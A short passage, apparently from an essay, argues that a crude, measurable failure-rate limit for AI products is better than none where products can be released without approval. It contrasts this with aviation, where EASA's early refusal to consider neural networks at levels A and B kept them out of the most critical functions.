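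Whether an imperfect standard is better than none depends largely on whether systems can be used without one. An aircraft cannot fly passengers until an authority approves it. EASA's early refusal to consider neural networks at levels A and B kept them out of the most dangerous functions while engineers worked on better methods, and a hasty standard would have let them in. Developers can release most other AI products unless a specific rule prevents it, so waiting for a perfect criterion leaves those products in use without any. For them, even a crude limit, such as a maximum failure rate that every tester can measure, would remove the worst products, provided that it did not displace stricter rules and that the certificate plainly listed the kinds of failure that were not tested.
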